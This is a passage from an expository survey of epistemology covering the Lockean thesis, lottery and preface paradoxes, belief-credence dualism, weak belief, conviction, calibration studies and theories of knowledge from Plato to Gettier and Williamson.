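The two cases challenge different halves of the Lockean thesis. The raffle suggests that high credence is not enough for rational belief, since many people would say that Ruth shouldn't believe that ticket 1 lost. It would be strange to say that Dora shouldn't believe the claims in her book. If she should believe them, and may combine them into a single belief, then rational belief doesn't always require high credence.

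### Raising the threshold to 1, or making exceptions

If belief required a credence of 1, Ruth would not believe that any ticket lost, and Dora would not believe what she wrote. This would remove both paradoxes, but most of what people ordinarily believe would no longer count as belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three objections to this requirement from Roorda. People can believe that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president of the United States while being more confident that he either was or wasn't a president. They can also believe it and sensibly refuse a bet that would win them a dollar if they were right and cost them a million if they were wrong. Finally, conditionalization can never lower a credence of 1, so once Ruth believed that there was solvent in the wells, no later evidence could properly change her mind.

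Some philosophers reply that a credence of 1 can come and go. In an example from Greco, a man glances at his computer and says without hesitation that it is 9:55. When someone then invites him to bet his life on it to win a penny, he refuses. On this view, he believed that it was 9:55 until he heard the offer. Silva objects that beliefs would then be too short-lived to serve their purposes. People store beliefs for later use, and knowing what others believe helps them predict what those people will do in many different situations.

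Making an exception for raffles would rule out every belief that falls short of certainty. Douven proposed that high credence is enough for rational belief unless the claim belongs to a set of claims that undermine one another. Ruth's beliefs about the tickets form such a set, because if she supposes that the other 999 tickets all lost, she has to conclude that ticket 1 won. But Korb had already shown that any uncertain claim can be put into such a set. For example, the claim that there is solvent in the wells can be combined with 1,000 statements, one for each ticket: "either there is no solvent in the wells or ticket 1 lost", "either there is no solvent in the wells or ticket 2 lost", and so on. Each of these is extremely likely, but since one ticket won, they can all be true only if there is no solvent in the wells. Under Douven's exception, Ruth therefore could not rationally believe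 that there is.

### Giving up the conjunction rule

Kyburg concluded that people are not always entitled to combine their beliefs, and Foley agreed, because small risks of error add up. Silva's example is twelve independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9. The probability that all twelve are true is only about 0.28, and it is hard to see how anyone could be entitled to believe something she can tell is probably false. On this view, Dora may believe each claim in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake. Her beliefs can't all be true, but they seem to describe a careful author's position honestly.

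Kyburg's view makes it harder for Dora to reason from what she believes. Suppose she is 0.99 confident that a letter dates from 1962 and, independently, 0.99 confident that the factory manager wrote it. She is then 0.98 confident that the manager wrote it in 1962. If the threshold is 0.99, she may believe that the letter dates from 1962 and that the manager wrote it, but not that the manager wrote it in 1962. Almost every argument with more than one premise combines beliefs in this way. A defender of Kyburg can say that Dora should track her credences as she reasons and stop when the total risk of error gets too high. That is good advice, but it means that her credences, rather than her beliefs, mostly determine which conclusions she may draw.

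### Requiring belief to be stable

Hannes Leitgeb keeps the conjunction rule by requiring more than a high credence for belief. In the simplest version of his theory, someone rationally believes a claim only if it would remain more likely than not given any new information compatible with her other beliefs. This rules out believing that ticket 1 lost. If Ruth learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, which is compatible with her other beliefs, her credence that ticket 1 lost would fall to 0.5.

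The theory also gives a plausible account of the wells. If Ruth learned that both sample bottles had been dirty, the tests would be worthless and her credence would go back to 0.25. She can therefore believe there is solvent in the wells only if she also believes that the bottles were not both dirty. That seems right, because someone who still seriously considered that both bottles might have been dirty would not yet have made up her mind about the water.

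In Leitgeb's version of the Lockean thesis, the threshold varies with the situation, and what a person may believe depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Ruth can believe that ticket 1 lost if she distinguishes only between ticket 1 winning and some other ticket winning, but not if she treats each ticket as a separate possible winner.

Kelly and Lin found a case in which the theory seems far too cautious. A doctor thinks that a very sick patient has a 1/2 chance of surviving exactly one month, a 1/4 chance of exactly two, a 1/8 chance of exactly three, and so on. She is more than 99.9% confident that he will not survive the year. But if she learned that he would live for at least twelve months, her credence that he would live for at most twelve would be exactly 0.5, which is too low for her to keep believing it. The same is true for any other number of months, so on this theory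 she can't believe any limit on how long he will live. Yet if she were very slightly more confident that he would live for exactly one month, and correspondingly less confident of exactly three, she could believe that he would live for at most two.

Lin and Kelly's own rule rejects a possible answer when another is more likely by a large enough factor. With a suitable choice of that factor, the rule lets the doctor believe that the patient will live for at most ten months. It still doesn't let Ruth believe anything interesting about a fair raffle. Staffel (2016) doubts that any purely formal theory, one that ignores what the beliefs are about, could capture the ordinary notion of belief.

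### Treating belief and credence as separate states

Perhaps no threshold works because belief is not a level of confidence. Silva describes Sam, who knows there is a 0.999 chance that his lottery ticket lost and is extremely confident that it did. But he doesn't say that it lost, even to himself. He doesn't throw it away, and when he makes plans he assumes only that it very probably lost. When he hears on the news that it lost, he isn't at all surprised. Silva concludes that Sam was highly confident that the ticket lost without believing it.

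A defender of the threshold could reply that Sam does believe his ticket lost, and keeps it only because keeping it is no trouble. That explains why the ticket is still in his wallet, but not why he refuses to tell himself that it lost. After the second test, Ruth tells the neighbours that there is solvent in the wells and stops giving the water to her children. Her credence is 0.99, lower than Sam's. If Ruth believes her claim and Sam doesn't believe his, no single threshold can explain the difference, because Sam's credence would meet any threshold that Ruth's does.

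Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, gives an argument that depends less on how people behave. Lottie has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She believes that its chance of losing is 0.9999 and bets accordingly, but cautiously forms no belief about whether it will lose. The ticket wins. Williamson says that Lottie was not mistaken about anything, but that she would have been if her credence had amounted to a belief that the ticket would lose.

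Lottie's credence was about as inaccurate as a credence can be by Joyce's measure, so in one sense she was badly wrong. But she has nothing to take back, whereas someone who had believed that the ticket would lose would have to admit an error. Williamson thinks that even a credence of 1 can fall short of belief. If someone tossed a fair coin infinitely many times, the chance of getting tails at least once would be 1, but heads every time would still be possible, and a very cautious person might decline to rule it out. On Williamson's account, Lottie doesn't believe that her ticket will lose because she isn't ready to rely on that claim when she works out what to do.

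Dualism is the view that belief and credence are separate and that neither reduces to the other. Its defenders have to answer the Bayesian challenge. If Ruth's beliefs support the same actions as her credences, they seem unnecessary, and if they support different ones, she should presumably trust her credences. Suppose the first test had been negative. Helen would be 98% confident that the wells were clean, and would probably believe it. But if wrongly leaving them open would cost the council £20,000, the remaining risk has an expected cost of about £345, so she should still pay £50 for a second test, and it is her credence that explains why. Jeffrey suspected that once we have credences, we have little use for the ordinary notion of belief.

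Many dualists answer that people couldn't manage with credences alone. Someone keeping track of 20 yes-or-no questions would have to consider more than a million combinations of answers. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder argue that belief simplifies reasoning by letting people treat a claim as true and ignore small chances of error. Jonathan Weisberg adds that belief keeps reasoning stable. This is a good explanation of why people have beliefs, but it also suggests that a creature with unlimited memory and patience could do without them.

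Lara Buchak thinks that even such a creature would need beliefs in order to hold people responsible. In an example that Jackson quotes, you leave your phone in a seminar room with Jake and Barbara, and come back to find it gone. You know nothing about either of them except that men are, say, ten times more likely than women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake took it should be about 0.91, but most people would say that you shouldn't believe he did it, and certainly shouldn't blame him. If a witness who is right 91% of the time had seen him take it, your credence might be no higher, but belief would be much more reasonable. Courts, too, are wary of convicting people on statistics alone. Buchak's *Belief, Credence, and Norms* concludes that no formula can turn a rational person's credences into her beliefs, because it matters what kind of evidence the credences rest on. This is also a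 problem for Kyburg's solution, since giving up the conjunction rule would still let you believe that Jake is a thief.

Credence can also be reduced to belief, instead of the other way round. *Credence*, by Moon and Jackson, defends the view that credences are a kind of belief and that the number is part of what the person believes. To be 0.9 confident that it will rain is to believe that the probability of rain is 0.9. This view suits Sam and Lottie. It is less convincing for small children and animals, which seem to be more confident of some things than of others but may have no concept of probability. Jackson has also argued for dualism, with Peter Tan, in *Epistemic Akrasia and Belief-Credence Dualism*. The paper considers people who believe a claim while having a low credence in it, and who therefore think that they shouldn't believe it. A parent might believe that a missing son is alive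 while admitting that he probably isn't. If belief were just high credence, nobody could be in this state.

Even if belief and credence are separate, philosophers still have to say which beliefs are rational. A dualist can say that Ruth may be 0.999 confident that ticket 1 lost without having to believe it, which deals with the raffle. Dora's book is harder, because if she can rationally combine her beliefs, she can rationally believe that the book has no mistakes while being 95% confident that it has at least one. Some philosophers accept this, while others would rather give up the conjunction rule.

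## Thinking so, being convinced and being certain

After the first test came back positive, Ruth told her sister, "I think there's solvent in the wells, but I'm not sure." This ordinary remark is a problem for many theories of belief. Philosophers usually suppose that believing a claim means taking it to be true, not merely finding it probable. But if "I think" expresses a belief, Ruth believes there is solvent in the wells while admitting she could be wrong, so believing may be much less demanding than they suppose.

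### The argument that belief is weak

John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre defend this conclusion in *Belief is Weak* (2016). They think that finding a claim likely can be enough to entitle someone to believe it, whereas many philosophers hold that people need as much evidence to believe a claim as to assert it. They take "think" and "believe" to stand for the same attitude, since "Tim thinks it's raining, but he doesn't believe it is" sounds like a contradiction.

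Part of their evidence is how people express doubt. "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds fine, while "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" does not. People seem to let themselves believe things they wouldn't flatly assert.

They also point out that "not" works differently with "think" than with "be sure". "Mary doesn't think it will rain" normally suggests that she thinks it won't, but "Mary isn't sure it will rain" doesn't suggest that she is sure it won't. Linguists call the first pattern neg-raising, and it is typical of weaker verbs. "Want" follows it, as "think" and "believe" do, but the stronger verb "need" doesn't. "John doesn't want to exercise" suggests that he wants to avoid exercise, but "John doesn't need to exercise" doesn't suggest that he needs to avoid it.

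Their most striking case, which they credit to Jeremy Goodman, is a race between three horses with chances of 45%, 28% and 27%. Someone who knows these figures can naturally say "I think horse A will win", even though she knows horse A will probably lose. If she is reporting a reasonable belief, then reasonable belief doesn't require a credence above 0.5, the one requirement that defenders of a threshold had agreed on.

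### Believing as guessing

In *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, Holguín (2022) explains such cases by proposing that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. Suppose one person has 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery, and 52 other people have one each. If someone asks who you think will win, you can reasonably name the person with 48. Holguín sees no lower limit on how probable the answer must be. If one person has 10 tickets out of 1,000 and 990 others have one each, you may still think that the person with 10 will win, even with a 1% chance. You may also answer that you don't know. Holguín concludes that what people think is, in many cases, literally a choice.

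Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, try to explain why some guesses sound sensible and others don't. Latif has to choose between four law schools, and judging by earlier applicants, the chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" is a good guess about where he will go, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" is a strange guess, although it is 62% likely to be true. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also strange, although it is slightly more likely to be true (70%) than "Yale or Harvard" (68%). According to Dorst and Mandelkern, guessers want to be both right and informative, and they trade one aim against the other. However they balance the two, their guess should never include one school while leaving out a more likely one.

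Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, describes a similar race between five horses, where "Ajax" (40%) is a good guess but "Cody or Ember" (18% and 1%) is a terrible one. According to the theory presented on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, a guess also conveys how the guesser ranks the possibilities, so "Cody or Ember" would misleadingly suggest that Ember had a better chance than Ajax.

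If beliefs are guesses, what Ruth believes can depend on what somebody asks her. Suppose she is sure the wells contain solvent but unsure where it came from. She gives the factory a 45% chance, a garage 28%, and somebody dumping it at night 27%. Asked where it came from, she can say she thinks it came from the factory. Asked whether it came from the factory, she should say she thinks it didn't, since that is 55% likely, even though she has learned nothing between the two questions.

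This is a believable account of how people answer questions, but it makes belief a poor guide to what they will do. Ruth thinks there is a 45% chance that the factory's owners are responsible, and she would be foolish to sue them on that basis. Holguín accepts that people can think something without being entitled to rely on it when deciding what to do. But then thinking so, in this sense, hardly differs from entering the publican's sweepstake.

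Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, also doubts that guessing follows the rules these philosophers describe. He describes two baseball broadcasters, Ben and Arden, discussing how a promising young player will do in his first turn at bat. Ben will only give percentages for the possible outcomes. Arden guesses that the player will walk to first base, which is not the most likely outcome. Clarke sees the appeal of Ben's view that a guess adds nothing worthwhile to the percentages. But if guessing is reasonable at all, and is something like choosing a bet, he finds it hard to see why Arden has to choose the most likely outcome.

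### Whether people have a stronger notion of belief

One of Clarke's replies to the argument for weak belief is that people often use "I believe" and "I think" to soften a statement, sometimes just to be polite, and not to report their state of mind. This could explain why "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds fine, but not why "Mary believes it's raining, but she's not sure" does too, since there the speaker is describing someone else.

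Clarke is also wary of drawing conclusions about the mind from neg-raising, because languages differ. The German verb *hoffen* allows neg-raising and the English "hope" doesn't, but it would be strange to conclude that English speakers have stronger hopes than German speakers.

His main reply is that English has other everyday ways of saying what people believe. He found some by comparing translations of a verse in Paul's letter to the Romans, including "we hold", "we maintain" and "we conclude". He then applied the tests for weakness to these phrases and to "is satisfied that". If Tim isn't satisfied that he can legally turn right at a junction, it doesn't follow that he is satisfied that he can't. We can also say that Tim thinks the turn is legal but isn't satisfied that it is. The phrases don't require certainty either, since Tim might have concluded that he can turn right without being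 certain of it.

One could fairly object that concluding something involves more than believing it, because it requires weighing the evidence first. Clarke accepts that the stronger notion may combine belief with something else, but his examples still show that ordinary speakers recognise a state stronger than finding a claim likely and weaker than certainty. *Belief is Weak* had suggested that philosophers might have invented this state.

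Williamson describes this stronger state, outright belief, as a disposition to rely on a claim as a premise when deciding what to do. How far people will rely on a claim often depends on the stakes, and few of us would rely on any claim no matter how high the stakes. Relying on a claim for convenience isn't enough for outright belief. Engineers calculate with Newton's mechanics because they believe it is close enough to the truth, though they know it is strictly false. A juror can also find the defendant's guilt more and more probable as the evidence comes in, yet put off believing in it until she has heard the closing speeches.

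Williamson argues that the weak view makes it puzzling why people talk about belief so much. On that view, if Ruth's confidence that it will stay dry drops from 51% to 49%, she goes from thinking it will be dry to thinking it will be wet. But the change makes little practical difference, because she would be sensible to take an umbrella in either case.

He accepts that "believe" sometimes means something weak. He thinks the standard shifts with the conversation, just as a tower can be tall for an Italian hill town but not for New York. Asking "Which horse do you think will win?" forces a choice and lowers the standard. A preacher who tells a congregation they must believe Jesus can save them raises it, because the preacher is asking for more than thinking it likely. Supporters of the weak view could answer that the extra strength comes from the religious setting rather than the word. But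 people also say, outside any religious setting, that somebody "fully believes" he passed an exam.

Williamson's view fits the examples better than a single weak meaning does. The horse race shows that people use "think" for the most likely of several unlikely outcomes, but not that they are in the same state when they think their keys are in their pocket. Ruth's opinion about where the solvent came from affects her life very differently from her opinion, after two positive tests, that it is in the wells, whichever of them we call a belief.

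### Being convinced

English has a common name for the stronger state, according to Silva, which is being convinced. His evidence for placing it between thinking so and being certain is how these sentences sound:

| What someone might say | How it sounds | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm convinced he's here, but I don't think he is." | Contradictory | Being convinced entails thinking so |
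| "I'm certain he's here, but I'm not convinced of it." | Contradictory | Being certain entails being convinced |
| "I think he's here, but I'm not convinced." | Fine | Thinking so doesn't entail being convinced |
| "I'm convinced he's here, but I'm not certain." | Fine | Being convinced doesn't entail being certain |

"Convinced" also behaves like "sure" when we add "not". If you aren't convinced that she is at home, it doesn't follow that you are convinced she is out.

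The stronger attitudes need better evidence as well. Silva imagines a doctor whose patient has a 52% chance of having one disease and a 12% chance of having each of four others. The doctor can reasonably think that the patient has the first disease, but can't rationally be convinced of it, let alone certain. American law has a standard of "clear and convincing evidence", which leaves room for a little doubt. Silva takes this as a further sign that people can properly be convinced without being certain.

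Silva also notices that people can be more or less convinced. A juror might be almost convinced that the defendant is innocent, or still convinced of his guilt but slightly less than yesterday. He therefore puts all three attitudes on one scale. Someone who thinks a claim is true is at least somewhat convinced of it, and someone who is certain is completely convinced.

Silva's view resembles the threshold view of belief, but his scale measures how ready a person is to rely on a claim, not their credence. Sam, for example, was 99.9% confident that his lottery ticket had lost but wasn't convinced that it had. Suppose a man looks in his wallet and sees only €10. His mother might then ask to borrow €5, a shopkeeper might ask him for €9, or a juggler might ask whether he has any money. His degree of conviction that he has only €10 is the proportion of such situations in which he would rely on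 the claim by asserting it, acting on it or reasoning from it.

The only situations that count are those where the man is thinking in his normal way and his evidence seems at least as good as it does now. If he later found a €20 note behind a receipt, he would stop relying on the claim, but that wouldn't show that he hadn't believed it before.

After the first test, Ruth might plan her week on the assumption that the water is bad, but say "probably" when the editor of the parish newsletter asks her about it. She would then be somewhat convinced. After the second test, she might drop the "probably" for the newsletter but still hesitate to swear to the claim in court. She would then be convinced but not certain. Certainty needn't require her to rely on the claim in every imaginable situation. We call a desk flat although a microscope would show bumps, and Silva thinks we can apply a similarly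 relaxed standard when we call people certain.

Degrees of conviction don't follow the rules for credences. If Sam's credence that his ticket lost is 0.999, his credence that it won must be 0.001. But his degree of conviction can be very low for both claims, because he relies on neither. Degrees of conviction also don't measure how hard it would be to change someone's mind. Ruth might rely on the test results in almost every situation and still stop relying on them at once if the laboratory rang to say it had mixed up the bottles.

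The main weakness of this account is that people can rely on a claim in one way and not in another. A neighbour might tell everyone that the wells are poisoned and still make tea with the water. In the simplified version that Silva works with, being ready to assert a claim can be enough for believing it, so this man might count as convinced. Most people would say that he isn't, because his use of the water is better evidence of what he believes than what he says. Silva admits that the simplified version may require too little for belief, and that a single number doesn't show such differences.

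Declan Smithies thinks belief simply is a feeling of conviction. Silva replies that the feeling usually accompanies a readiness to rely on a claim but can occur without it. Someone might leave a séance feeling utterly convinced that the dead can hear us but never rely on the idea again, and Silva wouldn't call her convinced.

### Two kinds of certainty

Silva's claims about certainty all concern psychological certainty, which is quite common. Goodman and Holguín (2022), in *Thinking and being sure*, point out that people are sure of their own names and of where they were born, and that being sure doesn't rule out having an experience that would change their minds. A woman who is sure she was born in Leeds might stop being sure if she found her adoption papers.

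Epistemic certainty is much rarer, because it requires grounds that leave no room for error. Dora's laboratory report is excellent evidence that there is solvent in the wells, but somebody could have switched the bottles. If any such possibility counts as room for error, the claim isn't epistemically certain for her, however sure she feels. A claim can also be epistemically certain for someone who doubts it. A nervous student might prove a theorem, check every line correctly, and still worry that it is wrong, though the proof leaves no room for error.

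Feeling certain doesn't guarantee being right, but it might still be a reliable sign, if people seldom felt certain of things that were false.

### How often people are right when they are sure

In *Knowing with Certainty*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977) asked people general-knowledge questions and how likely each of their answers was to be right. Answers that people called certain were right only about four times in five. In other experiments, people stated their confidence as odds. Someone who gives odds of 1,000 to 1 should be wrong about once in a thousand answers, but the participants were wrong more than once in ten. Even at a million to one, they were wrong about once in twenty. They were willing to stake money on these odds, so they weren't just speaking loosely.

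Psychologists call people well calibrated if they are right as often as their confidence implies, for example if they are right about 80% of the time when they are 80% confident. The participants in 1977 were badly calibrated, but the choice of questions may partly explain this. A good quiz question often has a surprising answer, and a quiz full of such questions will make sensible people look overconfident. In *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991), Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting asked people which of two German cities was larger. When the experimenters picked the cities at random, the overconfidence almost disappeared.

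People's confidence can also closely match their accuracy on questions that matter. Moore, Swift, Minster and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied thousands of volunteers who predicted hundreds of world events over three years. The volunteers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and by about 1 point among those who had been trained and worked in teams. Unlike most quiz contestants, they could revise their forecasts as news came in. Overconfidence was greatest in the most confident forecasts.

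Research suggests that an eyewitness's confidence is a better sign of accuracy when they first identify a suspect than it is later. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, John Wixted and Gary Wells (2017) reviewed studies of witnesses who picked a suspect out of a line-up. If the line-up was fair and the witness was highly confident at the first attempt, the identification was usually right. Confidence expressed months later, in court, is a much poorer guide. By then the witness may have heard that the police charged the same man, and may have pictured his face many times.

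Someone's certainty is often some evidence that she is right, and how much depends on what made her certain. It is better evidence of what she will do. A visitor who learns that Dora and Walter are both certain about the wells can predict that neither will accept a glass of tap water. To find out whether the water is safe, he would do better to ask why they are certain.

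## What turns a belief into knowledge

Dora and Walter are equally certain that the wells contain solvent, and both are right, but only Dora knows it. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about what turns a true belief into knowledge.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates and the orator Gorgias agree that belief can be false but knowledge can't, so the two must be different. The Greek word for belief here is *pistis*, which the writers of the New Testament later used for faith. Socrates uses the distinction to separate teachers from orators, since both persuade people. A teacher of arithmetic leaves his pupils knowing something, but an orator can't teach a whole law court about right and wrong in a short speech, so he can only make its members believe.

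Plato's *Meno* takes up the harder case of beliefs that are true. One man knows the road to Larissa, and another has never been there but has the right opinion about which road to take. Socrates says the second man would be just as good a guide, and Meno wonders why people value knowledge more than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless someone tied them down. True opinions are useful while they stay, but they tend to escape until we work out why they are true, which ties them down and turns them into knowledge.

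Suppose the second man meets a shepherd who swears that Larissa is the other way. He may well turn back, whereas a man who has walked the road before will keep going. But keeping a belief when someone contradicts it can't be enough for knowledge, because Walter would keep his no matter how many people disagreed with him. His grudge makes him hold it as firmly as the laboratory report makes Dora hold hers.

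### Knowledge and the possibility of error

Gorgias's second answer is in effect that knowledge is factive, meaning that only truths can be known. People do sometimes say things like "The medievals knew that the earth was flat", but Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, explain that such speakers are adopting the point of view of the people they are describing.

A person can only know what is true, but it doesn't follow that knowledge requires evidence that excludes every possible error. It has to be true that if Dora knows there is solvent in the wells, there is solvent in the wells. That doesn't mean evidence like hers could never mislead anybody. Similarly, a bachelor has to be unmarried to count as a bachelor, but he could have married.

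Some philosophers think that knowledge requires certainty. Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, observes that sceptics have built arguments on this idea, using both the psychological and the epistemic sense of "certainty". If knowing required grounds that left no room for error, Dora wouldn't know about the wells, and hardly anyone would know anything about the world. Most philosophers have looked for a less demanding standard.

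### Justification and Gettier's objection

The classic proposal is that knowledge is justified true belief, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* describes as true belief based on adequate evidence or reasons. This definition correctly implies that Walter, who has no evidence, doesn't know, and that Dora, who has plenty, does.

Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) gives two short counterexamples. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, though he has never counted them. His conclusion is true, and he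 has good reasons for it, but Gettier points out that he doesn't know it, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket rather than his own.

Gettier assumes that people can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about Jones. He also explicitly assumes that justification carries over when someone deduces one claim from another. Both assumptions are hard to reject. If nobody could be justified in believing a falsehood, only perfect evidence could justify a belief.

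An obvious repair is to require that knowledge not depend on reasoning from a false claim. This rules out Smith's belief, which he infers from the false claim that Jones will get the job, but it may not rule out similar cases in which the person hardly seems to reason at all.

### The stopped clock

Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a stopped clock at the moment it happens to show the right time. That person has a true belief about the time, but not knowledge. A Cambridge University Press blog post traces the case to Russell's book *Human Knowledge*, published in 1948, fifteen years before Gettier's paper.

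Suppose the church clock, which has always kept excellent time, stopped at half past four this morning. Ruth glances at it at exactly half past four this afternoon and believes it is half past four. Her belief is true, and the clock's long record justifies it, so a lack of justification does not explain why she doesn't know the time.

Some philosophers look instead at how the belief came about. A belief is reliable if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. This view can explain how small children and animals know things without being able to give reasons. But the stopped clock shows how hard it is to say which process to assess. Ruth's process could be described as reading the church clock, a method that has worked for years, or as reading a stopped clock, which gives the right time only twice a day. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and the definition of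 reliability doesn't solve it. The village raffle is also a problem for this view. Someone who assumes that each of the 1,000 tickets lost will be right 999 times, but she doesn't know that any particular ticket lost.

Robert Nozick proposed a different test, which is that the belief must be sensitive. A belief is sensitive if the person, using the same method, would not have held it had it been false. Ruth's belief fails this test because if it had been twenty to five, she would still have looked at the clock and believed it was half past four. Williams (2018) agrees that sensitivity deals well with the stopped clock. Nozick also required that the person would still believe the claim if it were true in slightly different circumstances, for example if Ruth had been standing a little closer to the clock.

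A clock that runs backwards between four and five o'clock causes trouble for both conditions. At four its hands jump to five and then move steadily back, so they show the right time at exactly half past four. Someone who wakes from a nap at that moment and reads the clock, not knowing that it is odd, will correctly believe that it is half past four. If it had been twenty to five, the clock would have shown twenty past four, and she would not have believed that it was half past. Her belief is therefore sensitive, but she was as lucky as Ruth. *There's Nothing to Beat a Backward Clock* concludes that Nozick's conditions are too weak.

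In other cases sensitivity is too strict a requirement. In an example from Ernest Sosa, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and a little later believes it is in the basement. If the bag had somehow snagged on the way down, the person would still believe it had landed. Yet most of us would say the person knows where the bag is.

Sosa and others prefer a condition called safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong in forming it as she did. Ruth's belief about the time was not safe, because she would have been wrong if she had looked up a minute later. The person with the rubbish has a safe belief as long as the chute works properly.

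The backward clock shows that defenders of safety have to count other beliefs that the same method might easily have produced. Whenever the sleeper wakes and believes that it is half past four, she is right, so that particular belief could not easily have been false. But if she had woken a minute later, she would have believed that it was 4:29, and she would have been wrong. Counting these other beliefs also explains why a lucky guess in arithmetic isn't knowledge. Someone who guesses that 17 × 19 is 323 has a belief that could not have been false, but he might easily have guessed 333.

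Safety may still not be enough. Suppose the church clock has stopped at half past four, and a neighbour secretly makes sure that Ruth only ever sees it at that time. She could not easily be wrong about the time, but she still doesn't seem to know it by looking at the clock. Duncan Pritchard discusses a similar case involving a broken thermometer and concludes that the person's own abilities must also explain why she is right. Alvin Plantinga uses "warrant" to mean whatever must be added to true belief to make it knowledge, and he holds that warrant requires the person's mental faculties to be working properly.

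### Why a 0.999 chance is not enough

Even with these gaps, safety explains well why Ruth doesn't know that ticket 1 lost the raffle. Suppose it did lose, and her credence that it lost is 0.999. She could still easily have been wrong, because the vicar only had to pick a different slip of paper. Safety depends on how similar a possible error is to what actually happened, rather than how probable it is.

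By contrast, if the parish newsletter reports that ticket 640 won, Ruth could know that ticket 1 lost, even if she is slightly less confident of it than she was before the report. She could reasonably be less confident if she had forgotten the odds and had only the report to go on, because the newsletter might print the wrong number more often than once in a thousand raffles. But for her to be wrong, somebody would have had to make a mistake and miss it, whereas any ticket can win an ordinary raffle.

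This explanation assumes that a misprint is a bigger departure from reality than a different slip of paper. That is plausible if the editor checks the number with the vicar, but if the editor is careless, perhaps Ruth doesn't know after all. The same doubt applies to her two positive water tests. If each laboratory randomly gives false alarms for one clean sample in twenty, it isn't obvious that she knows there is solvent in the wells, even though her credence is 0.99. Dora has a stronger claim to know, because a laboratory is very unlikely to find the factory's own solvent in three separate bottles by chance.

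### Taking knowledge as basic

Williamson thinks that philosophers were wrong to look for what must be added to true belief to make it knowledge. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he compares knowing to being red. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can say what else makes a coloured thing red without mentioning red. Knowledge might likewise entail true belief without being true belief plus something else.

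Williamson therefore explains belief in terms of knowledge. To believe a claim, on his account, is to be disposed to treat it as if one knew it, mainly by relying on it when deciding what to do. A dog that knows where its bowl is goes to the bowl. If someone has moved the bowl, the dog may go to the same place because of a mere belief, and we understand its behavior by comparing it with that of the dog that knows. This approach also explains why Lottie, who was 99.99% confident that her lottery ticket would lose, might decline to rely on that claim, since she can see that she doesn't know it.

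Williamson is sympathetic to the strict rule that people should believe outright only what they know. Daniel Rothschild objects that someone can rationally say, "I don't know Peter will come, but I fully believe it." Williamson replies that this speaker ought also to accept "Peter will come, but I don't know that he will", which is very odd to say even to oneself. That is a good reply when people realise that they don't know, but it is less persuasive about Smith, who had good reason to think he knew. He broke the rule, but it is hard to see what he should have done differently. Defenders of the rule can answer that he had an excuse.

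Taking knowledge as basic doesn't explain why Dora knows and Walter doesn't. Williamson accepts that knowledge requires safety, but doubts that we can always tell which possible errors are close enough to matter without first judging whether the person knows. In the case of the careless editor, for example, people who are unsure whether Ruth knows the raffle result will probably be just as unsure whether she could easily have been wrong.

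### Whether knowing requires believing

Nearly all of these theories assume that people believe whatever they know. Tamar Szabó Gendler (2005), answering a reader's question, traces two opposing traditions to Plato. One treats knowledge as a special kind of belief, while the other holds that having a belief about something excludes knowing about it, because we can know only the abstract objects that Plato called Forms. The remark "I don't believe it, I know it" doesn't show that knowledge excludes belief. People also say "I don't have some of the money, I have all of it", even though anyone who has all of the money has some of it.

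Radford's hesitant student is a more serious challenge, because he seems to know the answers in his history exam without believing them. The usual reply was that the case was too unclear to settle anything.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested the case on people who had not studied the debate. They offered passers-by on a university campus a candy bar to read a short story and answer one question about it. Some said whether the main character knew a certain claim, and others said whether the character believed it, with thirty people answering each question.

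| Story | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate has memorised the date of Queen Elizabeth I's death, panics in the exam, and writes the right year thinking it is a guess | 87% | 37% |
| Ben has read that a bridge is closed, but absent-mindedly drives towards it | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet has seen evidence that student athletes are as able as her other students, but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
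| Jamie has just watched a film about aliens that hatch in taps, and shouts when a friend turns on the tap | 83% | 30% |
| Tim dismisses overwhelming evidence that his wife is having an affair | 87% | 67% |

The differences for Ben and Tim were not statistically significant, but the other three were large. To explain them, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel develop Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency. A juggler may have the capacity to keep six balls in the air even though she usually drops one. Juliet has the capacity to use what she has learned about athletes, but she doesn't tend to use it.

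Rose and Schaffer defend the traditional view. They think Kate believes the date throughout, because it is still in her memory and guides what she writes, and that panic only masks the belief. On this account, people denied that she believed it because they took the question to be about what she was consciously thinking.

They first asked the same people both questions, and 18 out of 35 said that Kate knew the date but didn't believe it. They then changed the second question to ask whether she still believed it "in the sense that she still held the information in her mind". Now 61% said she both knew and believed it, and only about 20% said she knew without believing. This wording comes close to giving people the answer. A subtler version added a classmate, Dave, who had studied just as hard but was asleep during the exam. People first had to say whether Dave believed the date, and then considered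 Kate. Most said that Dave did, and again only about a fifth said that Kate knew without believing.

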